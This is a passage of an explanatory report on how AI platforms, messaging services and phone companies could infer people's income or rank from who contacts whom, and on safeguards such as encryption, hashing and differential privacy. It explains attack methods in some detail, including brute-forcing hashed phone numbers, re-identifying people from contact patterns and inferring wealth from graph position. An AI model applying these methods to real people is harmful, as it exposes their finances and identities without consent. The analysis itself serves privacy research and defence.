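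A platform that offers many specialised assistants or connected apps may also record who uses which. Unlike a star, this graph connects people to many products, much like the film ratings from which Yu and colleagues inferred gender fairly well and occupation poorly.

### Address books and group chats

The star argument applies only while the company has no record of ties between people. OpenAI lets users upload the phone numbers in their address books to find contacts who also use its services. According to its notice for non-users, last updated in February 2026, OpenAI hashes each number into a code and stores the codes on its servers, "associated with the user who uploaded them". It keeps checking the codes against its accounts, so if the owner of a number signs up later, it can suggest that the uploader follow them. OpenAI says it deletes the contact lists themselves after matching and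 doesn't store names.

A code stored with an uploader's account records a tie between two people, even if the hash hides the phone number. Suppose Ana has never used ChatGPT, but Ben, Carla and Dan have all uploaded address books that contain exactly the ties in our drawing. Ana's code appears in three uploads, so her degree is 3. The uploads also show that Ben and Carla have four contacts each and Dan has two. That is enough to calculate Ana's CI of 14, although she has given the company no data herself.

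OpenAI tells its own users less about this. In a notice updated in April 2026, it says it may keep coded numbers but doesn't mention the link to the uploader. It also tells non-users that they may have limited ability to exercise rights such as erasure, because importing takes only seconds. The contact list may be handled that quickly, but the codes stay on the servers for future matching, and neither notice sets a time limit for keeping them.

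The Europe policy also lists "the people with whom you interact" among the usage data OpenAI collects. None of this shows that the company estimates anyone's income. It says contact importing is meant to help people find and connect with each other. The company doesn't state in its notices how many users have uploaded their contacts, so we can't tell how much of the real network it has.

Group chats, which let people talk to each other and to ChatGPT in the same conversation, were another source of ties. OpenAI allowed a user to invite up to twenty people with a link, which anyone in the group could pass on. These ties would have been hard to interpret, because differences in CI can reflect the size of the groups and have nothing to do with money. If 20 students in a study group are all tied to each other and have no other recorded contacts, each has a CI of 18 × 19 × 18 = 6,156. In a group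 of three friends under the same conditions, each has a CI of 2.

OpenAI is phasing out group chats. Nobody has been able to start or join one since July 9, 2026, according to its *Retiring group chats in ChatGPT*. Members can still read the history, and those outside the UK can keep posting for now. OpenAI may therefore still know who shared a group with whom, but it will gain few new ties from group chats.

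Newer features could produce ties instead. Since August 2026, ChatGPT users have been able to share scheduled tasks with each other. In December, TechRepublic's *ChatGPT Space Expands to Plus* (2026) reported that Plus subscribers were getting a feature for making and sharing pages, slides and files. People probably share files with far fewer contacts than they phone, so ChatGPT likely records too few ties, for now, to place most users accurately. Uploaded address books are the main exception.

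Direct messages between users would produce a much richer graph. BGR's *ChatGPT Leak Hints User-To-User DMs Are Coming Soon* reported signs of this feature in October 2025, and OpenAI's June 2026 policy covers messages between users on some of its services.

### Assistants inside social networks

Meta has built its assistant, Meta AI, into all its apps, including WhatsApp and Facebook Messenger, according to BGR. Meta already has the kind of graph that researchers have tested, since the studies of long ties and of romantic partners both used Facebook data. Most nodes in Facebook's graph are people, who choose their own ties and range from poor to rich.

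The assistant hardly changes that graph. It adds one node with a tie to everyone who uses it, and an analyst can delete that node. The labels it adds could matter more. Someone who asks an assistant how to refinance a house or claim unemployment benefit reveals something about their finances, and homophily makes that information relevant to their friends too. Whether an operator combines these labels with the graph depends on its policies and the law.

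On WhatsApp, encryption prevents the operator from reading messages between people, but the operator still has to know where to send each message. An operator that keeps a record of these deliveries knows who messages whom but not what they say, much like a phone company.

Grok, the assistant on the social network X, is a less clear case. Many accounts on X belong to companies, celebrities or bots, and people can follow someone who has never heard of them. Such ties can still be informative. On Weibo, a similar network, label propagation predicted occupation about twice as well as chance. But replies and messages in both directions are probably a better sign of a real relationship. Unlike on WhatsApp, other users can see many of the ties on X, so an outsider could collect part of the graph.

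An AI company that doesn't run a social network can still obtain parts of a social graph. Continua offers a bot that people add to existing group chats by phone number or on Discord, according to Axios' *ChatGPT slides into our group chats* (2025). If one member adds such a bot, its operator could get a list of everyone in the group.

### Assistants that read messages and mail

Other assistants can read conversations held outside their own platforms. *ChatGPT can now search years of your texts* (Sataua, 2026) describes a plugin that lets ChatGPT search the Apple Messages conversations on a user's Mac. The plugin needs approval from the user but not from the other people in the conversations.

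An AI platform can read conversations without keeping a graph of them. According to OpenAI, ChatGPT reads messages only when a request calls for them and doesn't index them. The content stays on the Mac unless the user chooses to store the ChatGPT conversation in the cloud.

Even a full copy of one person's messages wouldn't be enough to calculate their CI. Ana's phone would show that she has three contacts, and a group chat might reveal that Ben and Carla know each other. But the company would have to combine data from several people's phones to learn that Ben has four contacts and Dan has two.

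Workplace assistants come closer to this because colleagues' mailboxes overlap. Since August 2026, some ChatGPT subscribers have been able to set up tasks that run when a Gmail message arrives or someone posts in a Slack channel, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT — Release Notes*. OpenAI also offers assistants called dots, which work across a user's apps without waiting for instructions. They are on by default in ChatGPT Enterprise, its product for large organisations, according to OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*.

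A tie between two colleagues is visible if either of them connects a mailbox. If a share p of the staff do so at random, the assistant's operator could see 1 − (1 − p)² of the ties, which is 19 percent when a tenth of the staff connect their mailboxes, 51 percent when three tenths do and 75 percent when half do. In a company that switches the assistant on for everyone, coverage of internal email could be nearly complete. The operator may or may not keep a record of the ties it can see.

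Some evidence suggests that such a graph would reveal people's rank. In *Inferring Social Status and Rich Club Effects in Enterprise Communication Networks*, Dong, Tang and colleagues (2014) studied two months of calls and texts among 50 managers and 182 subordinates at an Asian telecommunications company. They also used more than a year of email from Enron, the American energy company, covering 155 managers and about 22,300 other people.

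Managers at the telecommunications company called an average of about 25 people in two months, compared with about 10 for subordinates, but their calls weren't significantly longer. Managers were also more likely to connect groups that otherwise had little contact. To test this, the researchers scored everyone on how much they connected such groups and picked as many top scorers as there were managers. They then trained a model to tell managers from subordinates.

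| | Calls | Texts | Email |
|---|---|---|---|
| Managers among the top scorers for bridging | 70% | 55% | 43% |
| Managers expected by chance | 21% | 21% | 0.7% |
| Accuracy of the model | about 85% | 92% | 93% |
| Accuracy of calling everyone a subordinate | 78% | 78% | 99% |

The last row matters because most employees aren't managers. The model makes nearly two thirds fewer errors than the simple rule for texts, and about 30 percent fewer for calls. The 93 percent for email is hard to interpret because calling everyone in the whole network a subordinate would be right more often. It is informative only if the test used a more even mix of managers and subordinates. The bridging scores are better evidence for email, since managers were about 60 times as common among the top scorers as in the whole network.

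These accuracy figures reflect more than a person's position in the graph. The model used the number of calls and messages as well as the pattern of ties, and some of the patterns the researchers measured depend on knowing which of a person's contacts are managers.

The study also suggests that rules from the general population may not hold inside a company. Pairs of managers shared 12 to 17 contacts on average, while pairs of subordinates shared between about two and six. Managers formed a dense group of their own as well as connecting others. In the Facebook study, by contrast, richer people had a larger share of long ties, which are ties between people with no shared contacts. An analyst who treated shared contacts as a sign of lower status could therefore misjudge many managers.

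Within one company, people of higher rank usually earn more. The employer already knows what everyone earns and doesn't need to infer it, but an assistant's supplier or someone who steals the assistant's records may not know. A fraudster could use the same analysis to find people with the authority to approve payments. OpenAI's Europe policy doesn't apply to content that OpenAI handles for business customers, whose contracts set the rules.

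### Traffic between agents and tools

Some traffic on AI platforms runs between programs. An agent is an AI program that carries out tasks for someone, often by contacting other agents or tools. Two common standards for this are A2A, which connects agents to each other, and the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which connects agents to tools. Encryption hides the content of their messages, but an observer can still see which addresses the programs contact, when, and how much data they send.

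*From Privacy to Workflow Integrity* (Dangol, 2026) tested how much message metadata reveals about the task AI agents are carrying out. The experiment used official A2A sample agents, which ran on OpenAI and Gemini models and carried out nine kinds of task. Each kind came in three versions that used different combinations of agents. A classifier given only the addresses, times, sizes and directions of the messages identified the kind of task 67 percent of the time, compared with 11 percent for random guessing. It was right 37 percent of the time after seeing only the first 30 percent of a task.

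However, the classifier's advantage vanished on combinations of agents that weren't in its training data. Agent traffic was also no easier to read than other traffic between machines. Dangol is concerned that strangers may be able to see this traffic and act on it before a task is finished. In a closed test, an observer used the opening of a task to predict which item an agent would bid for, and almost always acted before the agent did.

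An observer has to be on the traffic's route, and a few companies are on many routes. Dangol looked up 1,424 addresses in the public MCP registry. Cloudflare handled the incoming traffic for 42 percent of them. Cloudflare, Amazon and Google together handled 75 percent, and the ten largest providers handled 92 percent. Each provider sees the traffic to its own customers' tools, which can be a large part of the graph but isn't all of it.

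Dangol also tested ways to hide the task:

| Defence | Accuracy compared with guessing |
|---|---|
| None | 6.0 times |
| New addresses for each interaction | 6.0 times |
| Messages of equal size, sent at regular intervals | 4.2 times |
| Both together | 0.5 times |

Changing addresses alone had no effect because the agents all worked behind one coordinating program, so their addresses already revealed little. In another test, over a live connection with six kinds of task, accuracy was still about twice that of guessing with both defences in place. The number of messages still revealed some tasks, and only a constant stream of dummy traffic hid them completely. Sending the messages through the anonymity network Tor made tasks take 22 times as long and, without new addresses, barely reduced accuracy.

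The experiment recovered tasks, not traits of the people who set them. To infer income from tasks, an observer would have to link an agent's traffic to one person over a long period, which new addresses would make difficult. The observer would also need to know some of these people's incomes to learn which tasks go with wealth. Tool names could make this easier, since Dangol points out that addresses often indicate a function, such as payments or contract review. If someone's agent contacted a wealth manager's tool every week, that tie alone would be a strong clue to their finances.

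An agent's position in the graph would matter only if its ties mirrored its owner's. An agent that contacts only a search tool and a calendar, as millions of others do, reveals nothing about whom its owner knows. If agents regularly arranged meetings or payments with other people's agents, each agent could stand in for its owner in the graph. The methods used on phone records might then work, but researchers would have to test them on this new kind of tie.

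### When the company can read the content

An AI company may not need a graph, because people tell its assistants so much about themselves. In *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026) examined 2,050 memories, which are notes that ChatGPT saves about a user for later conversations. They came from 80 regular users who had requested their data from OpenAI and donated it. ChatGPT saved 96 percent of the memories without the user explicitly asking it to remember anything.

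For 62 percent of participants, the notes included details of their economic identity, a term from European data protection law. These shares are approximate because a language model sorted the notes into categories and matched human reviewers only 74 percent of the time. The participants also used ChatGPT more than many people do, with at least 100 conversations each.

Most of these notes record what people told the assistant. *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (2026) distinguishes such memories from inferences, in which a system combines a person's words with general knowledge to conclude something the person never stated.

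Radway, Robert and colleagues (2026) tested inferences of this second kind in *Privacy Leakage Through AI-mediated Analysis of Smartphone Data*. They built an app called Priva-See and recruited 465 people to install it. With permission, the app sent their contacts, calendar entries, current location and ten of their photos to language models. Each participant then rated five inferences.

About 17 percent of the inferences concerned finances. Across all topics, participants rated 49 percent as accurate and another 17 percent as somewhat accurate. We can't compare these figures with the AUCs for phone graphs. Some inferences were vague enough to fit many people, such as one about a suburban homeowner with a moderate to high income, and the study didn't measure how often random statements of this kind would be right. But the researchers used open models from 2024 and limited computing power,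 so a large company could probably do better.

Priva-See used contact lists but treated them as text. It kept each contact's name, area code and organisation, because people often use the organisation field to note how they know someone. It had no access to the contacts' own ties, so it couldn't have calculated CI.

The objection is correct for people who use an assistant a lot. Someone who asks for help with a tax return reveals their income directly. The Dutch embeddings accounted for only about a quarter of the variation in income, even though they were built from a far more complete graph than most AI companies have. Content on one person's phone can also expose other people who never use an assistant. About 24 percent of Priva-See's inferences concerned "the user or someone close to them".

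### People whose messages the company can't read

A person's position in the graph is more useful when the company has little or no content about them, as can happen with non-users. In that case, content from users can make the graph more revealing.

Suppose a non-user has 25 contacts, and each has a one-in-three chance of using an assistant. Suppose also that a tenth of the contacts who use one have uploaded an address book with the non-user's number in it, and that the company knows the economic circumstances of 60 percent of these uploaders from their chats. Each contact then has a 2 percent chance of providing both a tie to the non-user and a label for their own economic circumstances, and the chance that at least one of the 25 does so is about 40 percent. If half the users uploaded their address books, it would be over 90 percent.

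The company could use chats to label the traits of users who upload their address books, then use those labels to guess the traits of contacts who have never written to the assistant. A guess based on one labeled user would be weak, but the company could make such guesses about millions of non-users.

People who use encrypted messaging are in a similar situation. The service's operator can't read their messages but may know whom they contact. The privacy of those messages also depends on the people who receive them. Dave Richardson of the security company Lookout told Sataua that people lose many of the benefits of encryption when they give an AI company access to such messages. The AI company may then receive some of the content, while the operator still has only the ties.

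Phone companies and network providers hold a lot of metadata, and so does anyone who buys or steals it from them. The AT&T records stolen in 2024 meet most of the conditions for inferring income, since the coverage is wide, most of the numbers belong to people and the customers range from poor to rich. The records lack income labels, which someone could get by matching the numbers to a bank's records or by surveying a couple of thousand customers.

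## Safeguards that leave the graph in place

An operator can keep its interaction graph and still protect its users by encrypting their messages, replacing their names with codes, deleting what it knows about their incomes or letting them opt out. These measures are useful, but anyone who has the graph's ties can still calculate users' positions in it.

### Encryption and secure enclaves

With end-to-end encryption, only the sender and the recipient can read a message, but an operator that records deliveries still knows who messages whom. Encrypting every message in our graph of twelve people therefore leaves Ana with the same three contacts and a CI of 14. Encryption does prevent the operator from turning what people write about their salaries and debts into income labels.

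An AI model has to read a request to answer it, which rules out complete end-to-end encryption for AI in the cloud, according to Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*. Apple, Meta and Google instead process some requests in secure enclaves, which are computing environments that even the company's administrators shouldn't be able to look into. For example, Meta uses its system to summarise WhatsApp messages, and according to Google's *Private AI Compute*, Google uses its own to summarise voice recordings on Pixel phones.

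An enclave hides a request's contents, but the sender's network address could still identify them. All three companies therefore send requests through a relay that another company runs. The relay receives the address but can't decrypt the request, and it removes the address before passing the request on.

The companies also have to check that a request comes from a genuine user without learning which one. The user's device generates a random number, disguises it and sends it to the company, which checks the device and signs the disguised number. The device then removes the disguise, which leaves a valid signature on a number the company has never seen. When the number and signature arrive with a later request, the company can recognise its signature but can't tell which device it signed for.

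Some routing data remains. Apple says the machines that distribute requests among its servers receive only this signed token and the few details they need to choose a model. Meta's system reveals more in some cases. *Private Processing for WhatsApp Overview* (Meta, 2025, updated October 2026) says some features use the relay only to set up a connection and then send requests directly, which may show Meta the user's address. When the model searches the web, a query of up to 100 characters also leaves the enclave in plain text, though Meta says it doesn't link the query to the user's identity.

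In Google's system, the main remaining clue to who sent a request is timing. A device fetches its token shortly before it sends a request, so if only one person is using the system at that moment, Google could work out who sent it. Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues (2025), who reviewed the system for Google in *Private AI Compute in the Cloud*, add that someone who regularly uploads large documents could stand out by request size. They rated the timing attack as hard to exploit, and Google replied that the number of people using the system at once makes it hard to match requests to users.

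Outside experts have also found weak points in the other two systems. Hess, Hussain and colleagues (2025), of the security company Trail of Bits, reported that changing encryption keys in Meta's system could de-anonymise users. In general, a company that gives one person a key nobody else has can recognise every request that uses it. Meta says that, to prevent this, it has another company, currently Fastly, distribute the keys.

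In *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute* (2026), Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues reverse-engineered Apple's software and found that data attached to the tokens could reveal which requests belong together. Apple limits the risk by sending all the necessary data only to the server that processes the request.

The relay also stops protecting users if its operator and the AI company pool their records. In Google's case, Anderson and colleagues think this would most likely happen through a court order.

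Even if these systems work perfectly, they do little to hide a person's position in the graph. They hide ties between people and an assistant, but those ties form a star, in which each person is linked only to the assistant and position reveals nothing. The enclaves help more by keeping labels from the company, such as what people tell the assistant about their finances. But Meta could summarise Ana's messages without seeing them and still know, from delivering them, that she is in touch with Ben, Carla and Dan.

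### Codes instead of names

Pseudonymisation replaces names or phone numbers with codes while keeping each person's records linked. If the phone company replaces Ana, Ben, Carla and Dan with K7, Q2, M5 and X9, its record that Ana phoned the other three becomes a record that K7 phoned Q2, M5 and X9.

| Name | Code | Degree | k-shell | CI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ben | Q2 | 4 | 2 | 15 |
| Carla | M5 | 4 | 2 | 15 |
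| Ana | K7 | 3 | 2 | 14 |
| Dan | X9 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Jon | R4 | 3 | 1 | 2 |

We can fill in the last three columns without the first. To see why, let A be a grid with a row and a column for each person, containing a 1 where two people have a tie and a 0 elsewhere. Person i's degree is the sum of row i:

kᵢ = Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ

Replacing names with codes changes the row and column labels of the graph's adjacency matrix but not its entries. A person's k-shell, PageRank and collective influence (CI) depend only on those entries, so they stay the same.

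A model that links position in the graph to wealth works just as well on records that replace phone numbers with codes. An outside analyst might conclude that the customer coded K7 is probably wealthy without knowing who K7 is. That is enough for a marketer, because the phone company has the list that links codes to phone numbers and can send K7 the offer.

Pseudonymisation is still worth doing. An employee with access only to the coded records can't look up a neighbour by name, and anyone who steals the records needs another source to match the codes to names.

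### Hashed phone numbers

Companies often replace phone numbers with codes made by a hash function, which always turns the same number into the same code and is hard to reverse. Because a phone company and a bank in Mexico used the same function, Fixman and colleagues could match calls to a file of more than 10 million bank clients. This gave them a graph with about 5 million ties between people of known income. If each company had used its own secret codes, the files wouldn't have matched, and the researchers would have had no incomes to learn from.

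Hashing doesn't hide phone numbers very well either. An attacker who knows the hash function can run it on every possible phone number, without having to reverse it. There are 10 billion possible ten-digit numbers, so a computer that calculates 10 million hashes a second could work out the code for every one in about 17 minutes. The attacker can then look up any code in the resulting list. Longer codes don't help, because they don't increase the number of phone numbers to try.

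A company can make this harder by choosing a deliberately slow hash function. If each hash took a tenth of a second, one processor would need about 32 years to try every number, though a thousand processors would need less than two weeks. The company can also mix a secret key into each number before hashing it. An outsider without the key can't build the list, but the company can, and so can any partner that holds the key to match customers. The same applies to hashed address books, such as those OpenAI stores.

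### Recognising people by their contacts

Even if nobody can reverse the codes, a person's pattern of contacts can identify them. In our drawing, Ana, Dan, Iris and Jon each have a unique position. Someone who knows that Ana has three contacts, two of whom know each other, can find her in the coded records.

In *Interaction data are identifiable even across long periods of time*, Creţu, Monti and colleagues (2022) tested this idea on 35 weeks of phone records from 43,606 people. In their test, an attacker has one week of records about a known person and tries to find that person in records from an earlier period, where codes replace names. The attack doesn't depend on matching codes, so it still works if everyone gets new codes.

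The researchers trained a graph neural network to turn each person's week of calls and texts into a list of numbers. The training compares three lists at a time, two from the same person in different weeks and one from somebody else. For each comparison, it tries to minimise

max(0, distance between the person's own lists − distance to the other person's list + λ)

where λ is a margin of safety. Suppose the person's own lists are 0.5 apart, the other person's list is 0.6 away and the margin is 0.2. The result is 0.1, so the network adjusts its weights to move the two people further apart. If the other person's list were 0.9 away, the result would be zero and nothing would need to change. To find someone, the attacker looks for the closest list in the coded records.

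| What the attacker's week of records covers | First guess correct | Right person among the top ten |
|---|---|---|
| The person's direct contacts | 14.7% | 34.7% |
| Also the contacts' own contacts | 52.4% | 77.2% |
| One step further | 56.7% | 81.7% |

A random guess would be right about once in 43,606 attempts. With data on contacts' contacts, the first guess was still right 24.3 percent of the time when the attacker's records were 20 weeks newer than the coded ones. With 16 weeks of records about the person instead of one, the success rate rose to 66 percent. Accuracy dipped in weeks with a national holiday, which suggests that the attack relies partly on people's weekly routines.

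Habits probably matter more here than position in the graph. The records included the time and direction of each call or text and the length of each call, none of which appears in a bare graph. Creţu and colleagues recreated an older method based on how many contacts a person's contacts have, and it identified 0.3 percent of people. Adding information about habits raised this to 8.3 percent. This suggests that removing times and call lengths would make people harder to recognise, though it doesn't show how well the neural network would do with ties alone.

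The attack also requires a lot of data. Someone who takes Ana's phone would mostly learn about her direct contacts. A police agency might also have records of her contacts' calls, and so might a company that gives everyone new codes each month but keeps the old files. Accuracy fell only slowly as the researchers added more people, but they didn't test the attack on a national network of tens of millions of people.

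Besides phone calls, Creţu and colleagues applied the method to Bluetooth records of which students at a university had been near each other. It correctly identified 26.4 percent of the 587 students from their direct encounters alone.

In the later paper *Temporal fingerprints for identity matching across fully encrypted domains*, Somin, Erhardt and colleagues (2025) matched people by timing, looking for accounts on different platforms with similar bursts of activity. Their method had an AUC of 0.78 across 500 marketplaces with more than 250,000 daily traders. This is far from accurate enough to pick one person out of thousands, but it could narrow down the candidates.

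Changing the codes regularly still has some value, because anyone who wants to follow K7 from one month to the next has to match the records, and some matches will be wrong. Creţu and colleagues argue that coded records need legal protection and limits on who can use them. The law's treatment of such records depends partly on how easily someone can match them.

### Deleting the income column

A company could delete the sensitive information itself, such as its record of customers' incomes. This keeps the figures from thieves and curious employees, but a model can still estimate income from other data.

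Fixman and colleagues compared methods for inferring income from a person's contacts. They used about three quarters of the people with known incomes to describe everyone's contacts, and the remaining quarter to train and test their models. The models had no access to the income of the person they were classifying, just as if the company had deleted it. The best model was still right for 71 percent of people who had a contact of known income.

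The effect of deletion depends on how many incomes the company removes. If it deletes only Ana's, it can still guess hers from Ben's and Carla's. If it deletes everyone's, it can no longer guess by majority vote. But a model already trained to infer income from position will still work, and a survey of one or two thousand customers could be enough to train a new one. To prevent these inferences, the company would also have to delete its trained models and avoid collecting new income labels.

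### When one person in ten opts out

Opting out is difficult because every tie involves two people. Suppose one person in ten opts out, at random, and everyone has 20 contacts. What this achieves depends on how the operator treats the ties:

| What the operator does | Ties left in the whole graph | Ties left for someone who opted out |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps all ties but promises not to score people who opted out | 100% | 20 of 20 |
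| Ignores only what those people report themselves | 99% | 18 of 20 |
| Drops every tie that involves them | 81% | 0 of 20 |

The second row describes a service that learns about ties from uploaded address books. A tie disappears only if both people have opted out, which happens for 1 percent of ties (0.1 × 0.1). Someone who opts out still has an average of 18 contacts who report knowing them. As in the earlier example, Ana could opt out and still have a CI of 14. If Dan opted out too, their tie would disappear and Ana's CI would fall to 6, still three times Jon's.

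Friends who opt out together get more protection. If half of a person's 20 contacts also opt out, the operator sees only 10 of that person's ties. But a person can't arrange this alone, and people who never joined the service may have no settings for opting out.

Dropping every tie of the people who opt out protects them, since the operator can't calculate a position for someone with no recorded ties. It does little for the people who remain, because they keep 18 of their 20 contacts on average, which is enough for the operator to compare them with one another fairly well.

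The promise in the first row also has some value, because it can spare people unwanted offers or a credit decision based on their contacts if the operator keeps the promise and nobody steals the graph.

### What people understand when they consent

Asking permission assumes people can tell what their records might reveal. For *Expanding Perspectives on Data Privacy*, Kahn, Pere and colleagues (2024) interviewed 124 people in rural Togo after the government used phone metadata to choose recipients for its Novissi payments. They asked 32 about privacy, including 15 about phone metadata.

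In early phone interviews, some people wrongly assumed that the records included what they said in calls and texts. The team then made picture cards to explain what phone companies record. The cards helped, but many people in the next round of interviews still couldn't imagine how anyone might use the records, for good or ill.

The 15 people who discussed metadata in the main study generally didn't consider their contacts sensitive unless they could see what someone might infer from them. One man didn't want his wife to see his mobile money transfers because they would reveal an affair. He was less worried about a list of his calls, because she wouldn't know what he had said. Several others realised that making a lot of calls could suggest that a person's business was doing well, which is close to the inference a wealth model makes.

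They worried mostly about people they knew. Neighbours might become jealous of someone's success, or a spouse might take the money. Eleven of the 15 were more concerned about people nearby than about large, distant organisations such as the government, which some hoped would help them if it knew they were poor. One 60-year-old man disagreed and felt that anyone with a phone "has nowhere to hide".

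People found it easier to judge specific uses. The researchers described four uses to 13 participants. All 13 approved of using phone records to find the poorest people and give them money, and all rejected using the same records to find poor people and force them to work. Ten also pointed out ways the records could mislead. For example, the money in someone's mobile account might belong to another person.

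The group was small, and many participants at first thought the researchers worked for Novissi, which may have made them more positive about the government. Still, their answers suggest that consent is more meaningful when the request explains what the operator wants to infer and why. People can answer "May we estimate how poor you are from your calls, to decide who gets a payment?" but probably not "May we process your metadata?" However, Ana can consent only for herself, and an estimate based on her CI also uses the calls that Ben, Carla and Dan make to other people.

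## Safeguards that change or withhold the graph

To protect its users' positions in the graph, an operator has to change the ties or avoid holding them. It can add errors to the ties, or to statistics calculated from them, before sharing either. It can also design its service so that it never learns who contacts whom. Adding errors to a published copy leaves the operator's original data unchanged, so errors limit what the operator itself can see only if they are added before the data reach it.

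### Differential privacy

Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much one person's data, or one tie, can change what an organisation publishes. The organisation meets the limit by adding random noise. Let G and G′ be two graphs that differ by a single tie, and let M be the noisy procedure that turns a graph into a publication. M is differentially private at the level of ties if, for every such pair of graphs and every set S of possible publications,

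Pr[M(G) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(G′) ∈ S]

The number ε (epsilon) is called the privacy budget. At ε = 1, adding or removing a tie can make any result at most 2.7 times as likely. A smaller ε gives stronger protection and requires more noise.

Suppose an analyst knows every tie in our graph of twelve people except whether Ana and Dan are in contact. Ana's degree is 3 if they are and 2 if they aren't. The phone company publishes her degree with noise added from a Laplace distribution, which is symmetrical and peaks at zero. *Privacy-Preserving Range Counting over Local Graph Statistics* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) gives the scale of the noise as Δ/ε, where Δ is the most that one tie can change the number. For a degree, Δ is 1, so at ε = 1 the scale is 1. The published number is above 3.5 about 30 percent of the time if the tie exists and 11 percent of the time if it doesn't. An analyst who started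 at fifty-fifty and saw a number above 3.5 should put the chance of a tie at 73 percent.

The protection is weaker if the company publishes everyone's degree this way, because the tie between Ana and Dan affects both their numbers. Zhao and colleagues point out that two independent reports on the same tie use twice the privacy budget.

Person-level protection uses the same formula, but G and G′ differ by one person and all of that person's ties. *Learning Privately from Graphs* (2026) explains that it therefore also covers each single tie, whereas tie-level protection doesn't cover a whole person. According to *N2E* (2025), a procedure that protects one tie at ε protects a group of k ties only at kε. For someone with 100 contacts, tie-level protection at ε = 1 becomes ε = 100, which allows some results to be about 10⁴³ times as likely with the person's ties as without them. To bring ε for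 all 100 ties together back to 1, the company would need to add noise of scale 100 to a contact count of 100. Without an assumed limit on the number of contacts, it would need noise of scale one million in a graph of a million people.

*Local Node Differential Privacy* (2026) points out that several earlier methods described as offering "local node privacy" protect only a person's own contact list. If Ana's phone hides her tie to Dan, Dan's phone may still report it.

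### What survives the noise

If the company adds tie-level noise of scale 1 to the degree of a person with 100 contacts, the published number will be between 97 and 103 in 95 percent of cases. An analyst can't be sure whether this person knows any particular person, but can see that they are unusually well connected. The noise matters more for people with few contacts. Someone with two contacts will appear to have more than someone with four about 14 percent of the time.

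Noise hides much more if it enters before the company has the data. With a method called randomised response, users' devices report whether each possible tie exists, but flip the answer with probability

π = 1 / (1 + e^ε)

which is about 27 percent at ε = 1. In a network of a million people, someone with 100 contacts would then show about 73 true contacts and 269,000 false ones. The company can correct for the average number of false contacts, using a formula that Zhao and colleagues give:

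estimated degree = (reported degree − (n − 1)π) / (1 − 2π)

where n is the number of people. The estimate is right on average, but its standard deviation is about 960. The company therefore couldn't tell someone with 100 contacts from someone with none or with 500.

This also defeats a guess based on homophily. Suppose half the population are high earners, but 60 of a person's 100 contacts are. This person's noisy list would contain about five more high earners than the list of someone whose contacts were evenly split, but chance alone typically changes that number by about 310.

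The company could still measure patterns across large groups. It could estimate the average degree of 10,000 people to within about 10, and the average for the whole network to within about 1.4. However, the noisy graph would be very large, since a million people form 500 billion possible pairs and about 134 billion of these would appear as false ties. The method also gives users no protection from the company if it delivers their messages and can record the true ties.

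Suppose instead that our phone company applies person-level protection to a model. It sorts its 10 million customers by CI into ten groups of a million, and the share of wealthy people rises from 15 to 35 percent, as before. If nobody has more than 30 contacts, deleting one person changes the CI of only that person's contacts and their contacts, at most 900 people. Each of them might move to another group, so the ten counts of wealthy people change by at most about 1,800 in total. Adding noise of scale 2,000 to each count is therefore enough at ε = 1. In 95 percent of cases, the noise changes a count by no more than 6,000, which shifts the group's share of wealthy people by no more than 0.6 percentage points.

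The company can publish these ten noisy shares as its model of how position relates to wealth. It can then calculate a customer's CI from the raw ties and look up the share for that group. The guess is almost as good as it would be without the noise, because the protection limits only what the model reveals about the people whose data went into it. Staying out of the training data wouldn't help the customer either, since the guarantee means the model would be almost the same without them.

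### Whether a prediction is a breach of privacy

Experts disagree about whether such a guess violates the customer's privacy. *Statistical Inference is Not a Privacy Violation* (Bun, Desfontaines, Dwork and colleagues, 2021) argues that neither learning the pattern nor applying it to someone violates privacy. The paper, co-written by Cynthia Dwork, one of the inventors of differential privacy, responds to Kenny and colleagues, who had predicted the ethnicity of about 5.8 million registered voters in North Carolina from their names and where they lived. The predictions were as accurate with differentially private census data as with the older data, and Kenny's team took this as a sign that the new system might not protect everyone's privacy.

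Dwork and her co-signatories compare the result to medical research. Studies have shown that smoking causes cancer, so anyone who knows that Mr S, aged 40, smokes can conclude that he has a raised risk. Researchers established the link before he was born, so they can't have violated his privacy. The group writes that calling this a violation would "define science to be a privacy attack". In their view, the accurate predictions showed that the census data were still useful, as the Census Bureau had intended.

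Differential privacy compares what an observer would learn with and without Mr S's own data. An alternative test would measure how much the observer's beliefs about Mr S change after a publication, but *Bayesian and Frequentist Semantics for Common Variations of Differential Privacy* (2022) objects that this test would count even general knowledge about smoking as a violation. *What to Consider When Considering Differential Privacy for Policy* (2024) adds that banning all statistical inferences would prevent most scientific research.

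In *Predictive privacy*, Mühlhoff (2023) draws a different conclusion from the same example. A study can establish that smokers get cancer more often, but treating one smoker, Alice, as a likely patient is a bet on a single case. He calls this step from the population to the person the "prediction gap". He defines a violation of predictive privacy as a prediction made about someone without their knowledge or against their will that could lead to unequal treatment. The prediction doesn't have to be correct, so the customers our phone company wrongly classifies as wealthy have as much cause for complaint as those it classifies correctly.

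Mühlhoff lists differential privacy as a remedy for re-identification but not for prediction. In *How machine learning methods that claim to protect privacy fuel discrimination*, he argues that differential privacy can make matters worse, because people who trust the guarantee may share more sensitive data, which companies can use to train models that they then apply to everyone else. He suspects that the industry promotes the technique for this reason, but offers no evidence for this.

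Differential privacy puts no direct limit on how accurately an attacker could infer traits from released data, as *RAPID* (2026) notes in proposing a way to measure that accuracy. *Making Sense of Private Advertising* (2025) gives the example of advertisers, who can build an audience from identifiable people, such as those on a mailing list, and apply what they learn about the group to its members. *Enforcing Demographic Coherence* (2025) argues that making an algorithm more confident that someone has a trait can itself cause harm.

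The smoking example assumes the observer already knows that Mr S smokes. With an interaction graph, the observer's knowledge of a person's ties deserves most of the scrutiny. A phone company has Ana's ties because it connects her calls, and she never offered them as evidence of her wealth. Someone can accept that learning how CI relates to wealth is ordinary science and still object to applying the result to Ana's ties.

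Mühlhoff's definition also has a problem, because programmes such as Togo's emergency payments are meant to treat people unequally. The people Kahn and colleagues interviewed in Togo judged uses of phone records by their purpose, which favours limiting what organisations may do with predictions over banning prediction. *What to Consider When Considering Differential Privacy for Policy* likewise suggests combining differential privacy with rules on how organisations use data.

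### Making people look alike

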